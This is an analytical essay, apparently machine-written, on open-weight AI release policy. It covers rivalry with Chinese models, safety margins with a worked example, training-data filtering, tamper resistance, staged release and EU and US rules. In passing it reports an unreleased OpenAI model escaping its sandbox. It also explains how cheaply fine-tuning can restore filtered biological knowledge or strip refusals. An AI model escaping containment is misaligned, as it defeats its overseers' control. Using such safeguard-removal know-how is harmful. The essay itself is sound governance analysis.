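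### The case for outcompeting Chinese open models

The argument from national rivalry is that if American developers keep their models private, users will build on Chinese ones. Companies and governments around the world adapt open-weight models for their own use, and many of the strongest are Chinese. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for leading open models based on American values. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

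This argument has plainly made developers more willing to release open models, but there is much less sign that it has moved a threshold. Although OpenAI published gpt-oss during this rivalry, it still required the model to stay below High capability. Neither OpenAI's competitor clause nor Anthropic's old one distinguishes between American and Chinese rivals, and neither company has cited competition with Chinese open models as a reason to redefine a dangerous capability.

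However, OpenAI measured the marginal risk of gpt-oss against three Chinese models. By that measure, each stronger Chinese release makes the next American one look less risky.

The two justifications can also conflict. A developer can defend a release by showing that its model is no more dangerous than the Chinese models already available. But a model meant to outcompete them has to be better in some way, and if it is better at coding or at long independent tasks, it may well be better at hacking too. A developer can avoid the conflict by competing on price, language or trust, as Ergo seems to be doing. The Rundown AI reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of Opus's cost. It also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

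National rivalry could also affect release decisions by changing how companies judge benefits. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows lower security levels if the company decides that the benefits of publishing weights outweigh the risks, and Meta weighs benefits when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold. Someone who believes that American leadership in open models matters greatly could count it as a benefit and approve a release they would otherwise have refused. The text of the threshold would stay the same, so outsiders could see the change only if the company published its reasoning.

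### Restraint despite competition

Competitive pressure does not always prevail, since several developers have accepted delays that helped their competitors. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed gpt-oss so that the company could run more safety tests. Moonshot published Kimi K2 that same month, but OpenAI still waited until August to release its model.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had interrupted the training of its most advanced models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later described a pause in September that covered both training and evaluation and put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman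 had accepted in advance that the shift towards safety would require some sacrifice, but thought it worthwhile to keep up confidence in US companies.

Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model from November until at least January, and that no security incident prompted this. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. 第一财经 adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work, and would delay further if the model did not meet its standards in January.

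A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another US company. Amodei said the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public only eleven days before the announcement. New shareholders are an obvious source of pressure to avoid delays.

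These cases show that developers sometimes slow down despite competition. They are weaker evidence about capability lines, because a company could delay training for six weeks and then apply a looser line when deciding what to do with the model. OpenAI's pause also followed an incident, which gave it more reason than usual to stop. And gpt-oss was the only delayed model whose weights were meant to be released.

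The companies do not treat voluntary restraint as enough. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's appeals for a slower race in September. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law to block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He rejected a complete halt, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but proposes shared safety standards. These requests suggest that the companies feel competitive pressure, since a company that felt none would have less need to ask for rules that bind its rivals.

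Restraint by Chinese developers is more directly relevant to open weights. DeepSeek's tiers made its strongest models harder to publish, although the company had strong commercial reasons to keep its existing practice. 观察者网 reports that many developers responded with worry that DeepSeek would stop publishing weights, and that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot made a similar claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

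These promises are recent and may not last, but they weaken the argument that American restraint is pointless because Chinese developers will publish anything. If the leading Chinese companies hold back their most dangerous models, an American developer that publishes a comparable one adds more risk than it would if they had published theirs.

### Telling competition from other causes

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks that referred to other models in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's open-weight R1 drew worldwide attention. An earlier deadline explains the timing well enough without any reaction to a Chinese rival. Many leading companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing theirs for the first time. Anthropic's broader clause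 came three months before R1.

OpenAI's clause is similarly ambiguous. The Decoder notes that it appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Competitive pressure could explain both. OpenAI explained that it now improved its models more often and had built automated tests to keep up, though faster releases could themselves be a response to rivals.

The pattern of changes to developers' requirements would be better evidence. If competition drives the changes, developers would loosen their requirements soon after a rival's release, mainly for the kind of danger in which that rival has moved ahead, and tighten them again if the rival adds safeguards or withdraws its model. A company that only wants to avoid its own rules would change them shortly before one of its own models crosses a line, whatever its rivals had done. If new knowledge is the cause, changes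 would follow new experiments or threat analysis, and some would make the rules stricter.

By these standards, the revisions so far have different causes. Anthropic's February 2026 changes are the strongest example of competition's influence, because the company cited competition as a reason, although it was preparing for a situation it thought had not yet arisen. Competition is a poor explanation for its July redefinition of accelerated AI research, which addressed a wording problem and came when Anthropic's own models were close to the threshold. OpenAI's stated reasons for dropping persuasion did not concern rivals either.

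Internal records, such as drafts and minutes, could reveal more than public statements about why a company changed a requirement. They would show whether the company discussed a rival's model before the change, and whether its safety staff had already proposed the change for other reasons.

Cybersecurity may soon provide a clearer test. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity in July 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with comparable abilities should appear between November 2026 and February 2027, and OpenAI could then try to meet the conditions of its clause. A public adjustment would be the first direct evidence that a rival's release had changed what the company requires. If OpenAI keeps its requirements unchanged once such models are available, the case that competition is the main cause will be weaker.

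## Safety margins and other ways to hold a line in place

A safety margin is the distance between a model's measured ability and the line. In the earlier invented example, the developer published a model that scored 40 against a line of 60, which left a margin of 20 points. That was too small to cover an elicitation gap of 23 points, or the 25 points that new tools and further training later added.

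### What a margin has to cover

A released model stays below the line if:

M + e + G(T) < L

M is the model's measured score and L is the line. e is the allowance for test error, including ability that the testers failed to draw out. G(T) is the most that other people's tools, scaffolds and training are likely to add to the score in the T years after release.

Suppose the model scores 40, the line is at 60 and the developer allows 5 points for test error. That leaves 15 points for later gains. The table adds the score, the error allowance and the later gains, using three estimates of those gains.

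| Years after release | Low: 3 points a year | High: 8 points a year | Shrinking: 8 points in the first year, then half as much each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 48 | 53 | 53 |
| 2 | 51 | 61 | 57 |
| 3 | 54 | 69 | 59 |
| 4 | 57 | 77 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 85 | 60.5 |

The model takes five years to reach the line on the low estimate, but crosses it before the end of the second year on the high one. If the gains shrink, they never total more than 16 points, which is still just enough for this model to cross.

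A developer can also use the condition to work out the highest score a model can have and still be released. To cover two years, the score has to be below 49 on the low estimate and below 39 on the high one. The model that scored 40 therefore passes on the low estimate but fails on the high one, and nobody can check either estimate on the day of release.

The allowances for test error and later gains can overlap. If the testers used a poor scaffold and someone later builds a better one, the improvement could count as either. Counting it twice makes the margin wider than it needs to be. Leaving it out is worse, and this can happen if the testers and the forecasters each assume the other group has counted it.

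### How long the margin has to last

For a hosted model, T can be short. The developer can retest the model after six months and add safeguards or withdraw it, so the margin only has to last until then. Published weights stay in circulation, and people can go on improving them for as long as anyone finds it worthwhile.

Stronger models may end that period. Suppose the best open-weight score also starts at 40 but rises 12 points a year through new releases, while the old model gains 8. After a year the best model scores 52 and the old one 48, so an attacker who can use either has little reason to choose the old one. Open-weight models have been improving quickly, which suggests many releases will be out of date long before they reach a line.

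A developer can't rely on this for long, though. The newer model may itself have crossed the line, which makes the old release irrelevant but leaves the public no safer. And if every developer kept its models below 60, no open-weight model would score higher, so the best existing ones would stay in use for years while outsiders improved them. Each margin therefore has to last longer when the ceiling works well.

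An old model may also remain the cheapest to run, so attackers might keep using it after better ones appear.

If gains shrink quickly enough, a developer can set a finite margin that allows for all future gains. In the last column of the table, a model that scored below 39 would never reach the line. Some evidence suggests that gains from any one technique, such as repeated attempts, shrink, but new techniques can restart the growth. A developer could instead choose a period for the margin to cover, publish its reasons, and specify what would make it reconsider.

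### Margins that developers have written down

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, which took effect in September 2023, gives the clearest numbers for a safety margin. It measured the margin in "effective compute", roughly the compute needed to produce a model of the same ability if training methods had not improved. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer.

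If a model becomes dangerous at effective compute D, a sixfold buffer means the tests should raise an alarm at D/6. A model that only just avoids the alarm could grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test, which would bring it to two-thirds of D and leave a factor of 1.5 before it became dangerous.

That margin is small compared with the fivefold and larger gains from single enhancements described earlier. To limit what the margin had to cover, Anthropic planned to test with the best elicitation techniques it knew and to repeat the tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also counted a model as dangerous if extra work could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost. Most known enhancements cost less than that, but the rule covered only techniques that existed at the time.

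Anthropic built a second buffer into its tests of whether a model could operate and spread on its own. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because the company expected a 10% success rate to be easy to improve. Passing half the tasks was enough to reach the threshold. Even under this cautious rule, a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail a task about 35% of the time, assuming its attempts are independent.

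The policy also covered models already in use. If Anthropic discovered that testers had underestimated one, it would stop offering that model to new customers, look for serious risks among existing customers, and add safeguards in an emergency. It expected the buffer to usually make full withdrawal unnecessary. None of these steps works for a model that people have downloaded, so a sixfold buffer that was adequate for Claude could have been too small for an open-weight model of the same ability.

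In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure with the more general requirements described earlier. It kept the fourfold trigger for full testing but lengthened the interval from three months to six. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accepted the longer interval for the time being but warned against relying on tests up to six months old once models were close to being dangerous and progress was faster. Testing the final model before every release would be safer, although it would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests.

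The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has no numerical buffer, and DeepSeek's documented margin has no fixed size either.

In Europe, a margin is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of capability for the main risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must then apply a safety margin that takes account of three things:

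- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model improves after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because testers drew out too little or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- Safeguards may fail, for example because someone gets round them or switches them off.

The first two match G(T) and e. The third matters less for open weights, because a careful developer will already assume that users can remove the safeguards. The Code requires a margin "appropriate" to the risk but doesn't set a number or a period, so two companies could follow it and choose very different margins for the same model.

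A developer could choose a safety margin by measuring how much its earlier models' scores rose after release. Suppose it retests its last five open-weight models, each a year after release, using the best methods then available, and finds that their scores have risen by 4, 5, 7, 9 and 14 points. A margin of 7 would have been too small for two of the five, and a margin of 10 for one. Five models are too few for a reliable forecast, but they are a better starting point than a guess. Outsiders could collect the same figures, since anyone can download the models.

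Developers who sign the Code must also describe their margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Stating these conditions could be more useful than giving a number. A developer might write, for example, that its judgement assumes no scaffold will double the model's success rate on long attacks. If someone then publishes such a scaffold, the developer would struggle to argue that its justification still holds.

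### Whether open release needs a lower line

The condition sets a lower maximum score for open release than for hosted release, even when the danger level is the same. On the high estimate, six months of gains add 4 points, so a company that retests its hosted model twice a year could release one that scores just under 51. An open release that has to stay below the danger level for two years needs a score below 39. The hosted model also has filters and monitoring, which would allow an even higher score.

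Thieves can steal a hosted model's weights, which is a reason for more caution with hosted models but doesn't make open release any safer. In 2023, Anthropic reasoned that this risk meant a developer should judge every model as if its weights might become public. It defined its ASL-3 level by a model's underlying knowledge and abilities because a thief could fine-tune away the refusals. But a theft may give the weights to only one group, while publication gives them to everyone, and good security makes theft less likely.

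A stronger reply is that a lower line blocks models that would never have become dangerous. On the low estimate, a model that scores 45 would reach only 56 after two years, even with the allowance for test error. A developer that planned for the high estimate would withhold it anyway, which would hurt researchers and companies. According to Thinking Machines, it is only because researchers could study open weights directly that people know how shallow models' refusals are.

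The right safety margin depends on the danger. In biology, one mistake could contribute to deaths, and outsiders can do little to prepare. In hacking, defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, so withholding it does more harm. A much lower line for open weights is therefore easier to justify in biology than in hacking.

Some frameworks keep one line but attach different consequences to crossing it for hosted models and published weights. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, which METR does not present as an ideal policy. Under its biology tier, a company could still host a model over the line if it checked users' identities, filtered requests and monitored use, but it would not publish the weights. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar effect because it required a model over ASL-3 to pass expert testing in every form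 in which the company offered it, and Anthropic thought this might be impossible for published weights. These rules cover models that have crossed the line, but a developer still has to decide how far below it an open-weight model should be.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Margins allow for later gains, while filtering dangerous material out of the training data tries to make those gains smaller.

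The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then examined those more closely. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

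The filtered models scored much lower on proxy questions about biological threats, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences added after the main training had withstood.

Overcoming this barrier still costs little money. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in under nine hours, which would cost about $40 at the rate used earlier. Collecting and checking the text is probably harder for an attacker.

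Filtering also does little against tools that supply the missing information. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a text containing the answer. But a model that knows nothing about a subject may search the web badly, as human beginners do compared with experts. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Until there is one, a developer that filters its data should test the model with web search on, because a test without search could make the filter look more protective than it is.

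Results from other filtering projects vary. The effect seems to last better when developers remove a whole area of science than when they remove a narrow topic or try to prevent a general tendency such as rudeness. Wallace and colleagues found little benefit from the filtering of gpt-oss. These projects are hard to compare because developers seldom publish how much they removed. Filters also miss some documents, especially in languages their designers did not plan for, and delete some harmless ones. A developer may discover these mistakes only after an expensive training run.

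Filtering may also work less well on larger models, which may learn more from the few dangerous documents the filter misses or work out the missing facts from ordinary science. It is poorly suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering is therefore most promising for limiting gains from further training in biology, where later gains are hardest to measure.

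### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have also tried to protect models after the main training. In one approach, the training software simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights to make the simulated attack less effective. Other methods disrupt the model's internal signals on dangerous subjects, or train it on false information about hazardous procedures.

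These defences are much weaker than their developers' tests suggest. Papers often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only a few hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and ordinary safety training often fails within dozens of steps. The models that resist longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

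One reason defences fail may be that developers train each one against a narrow set of attacks. A model that resists one kind of fine-tuning can still fail if someone fine-tunes it with different settings, removes part of its network or merges it with another model. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or building in resistance from the start of training, but they acknowledge that training may never remove some knowledge deeply enough.

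Even perfect tamper resistance would only stop outsiders from restoring or adding certain abilities by changing the weights. They could still build better scaffolds, and earlier tests could still have missed what the model could already do. A developer should reduce its safety margin on account of tamper resistance only after independent attackers have tried to defeat it.

### Releasing in stages

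Staged release, which Thinking Machines favours, lets a developer observe some of the later gains before it gives up control of the weights. After monitored access and before publishing the weights, a company can offer hosted fine-tuning through a service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, where customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the company's servers.

Hosted fine-tuning is valuable because further training is one of the largest sources of later capability gains. It lets outsiders try many of the changes they would make to an open model, while the developer can monitor the results and cut off access. Casper and colleagues add that a developer using such a service to rehearse an open release would usually not want to restrict the training data, because it needs to see realistic misuse. Leaving the data unrestricted makes the rehearsal more informative but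 also riskier, so the first users should be people the developer has vetted.

The table of gains shows how a stage could help a developer that doesn't yet know whether the low or the high estimate is right. If it hosts the model for a year and the score rises from 40 to 43, the low estimate looks more accurate and publication is easier to defend. If the score rises to 48, the developer can keep the weights private. Without the stage, it would have learned this only after publishing them. Staging also reveals elicitation gaps, because thousands of users will try prompts and tools that a small test team did not.

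A release stage is informative only if it lasts long enough. Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3, in which they could find an obvious ability that a test had missed, but could hardly see the effect of a year's improvement in scaffolds. Longer stages delay the benefits of open weights and give rivals time to publish first. Users of a monitored service may also behave better than people who download the model, so the gains observed during a stage are probably smaller than those after open release.

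Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next. This is a serious gap, because a company that has promised open weights may treat each stage as a formality. The company does say that the stages need not end in publication.

Other forms of partial release let developers keep some control for longer, but none is ready for leading models. A developer can publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, but attackers have easily reconstructed small missing portions. It can tie a model to approved hardware, which few users have. It can also encrypt the model so that people can run it without reading the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

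### Ceilings and outside testers

An absolute ceiling prevents drift caused by competitors, as long as it doesn't depend on what competitors release. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to relax its protections if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but it excluded the effects of other companies' language models. Anthropic said it feared a "race to the bottom".

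It is hard to turn such a ceiling into a test that stays the same. METR's template offers one solution for biology. By August 2025, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had all treated their models as possibly over their biology thresholds. Under the template, a developer presumes that any model with similar scores on biology tests is also over the line, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, indicates otherwise. Because the comparison is with named models at a fixed date, a stronger rival can't raise the ceiling.

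This depends on the tests remaining valid. Once their questions leak into training data, models will score higher without becoming more dangerous, and developers will have a good reason to replace the tests. They should then run both the old and new versions on the same models. Otherwise, the new tests could raise the ceiling without anyone noticing.

A ceiling also binds only the companies that adopt it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. They add that Meta published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own framework. Even a well-chosen ceiling does little if nobody can check whether a company has applied it.

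Outside testers can do part of that check, and they are the main remedy for poor measurement. Under the EU's Code, a developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to provide access, but a developer that does so might still hold back a version trained to answer everything, which would save testers a lot of work if they had it.

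If testers find a higher score after a model's weights are openly released, the release can't be undone, so the important testing comes before publication. The independence of reviewers also matters. Anthropic now requires that outside reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company, and that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, approve the choice of reviewers. The company acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. It requires a full review when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, and the trust can request a review of all or part of any other report.

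The same policy has two useful safeguards against relying too heavily on comparisons with other companies' models. If such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from other models. An open-weight developer could adopt both rules and still consider marginal risk in its decisions.

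### What the law requires when something changes

The law does more to reveal changes to capability lines than to prevent them. A company that signs the EU's Code must record how and why it changed its framework, with a version number and date, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also reassess the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or hasn't been followed. The European Commission's text doesn't prohibit raising a threshold, but the company has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

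California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed required an annual review and publication of any material change, and Hochul secured amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. Requiring a public justification makes it harder to loosen a threshold quietly, though a weak one may still satisfy the law.

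The EU rules are more detailed about changes to a model. A company that follows the Code must update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples closely match the ways released models change: further training, new tools, more computation at use, and better testing methods. If the company itself changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing has changed.

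The Commission treats a developer's later work on its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, according to guidelines quoted by METR. Under the Commission's guidelines, people who download and modify a model normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Useful fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%, so almost nobody who improves an open-weight model will have to report it. California's law likewise applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of compute, which leaves out people who fine-tune someone else's model with little compute.

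The original developer therefore has to find out what others have done with its model. The Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums, offering rewards for reported flaws, and supporting outside research. If the developer learns that its model crosses the line when used with a new scaffold, it must reassess the risk and may have to withdraw the model. Existing copies of an open-weight model would remain in use, but reporting the problem quickly would still warn the authorities.

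The Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can meet their duties in ways other than following the Code.

The EU rules also contain relative lines. Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if anyone can download a more capable model. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little, but each stronger open release exempts more hosted models.

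The scope of the strictest duties could move in the same way. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter expected these duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They read the AI Act as concerned with risks specific to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and they urged the Commission to enforce it that way. If it does, an open-weight model could fall outside the strictest duties as the frontier advances, even while outsiders are still making the model more capable.
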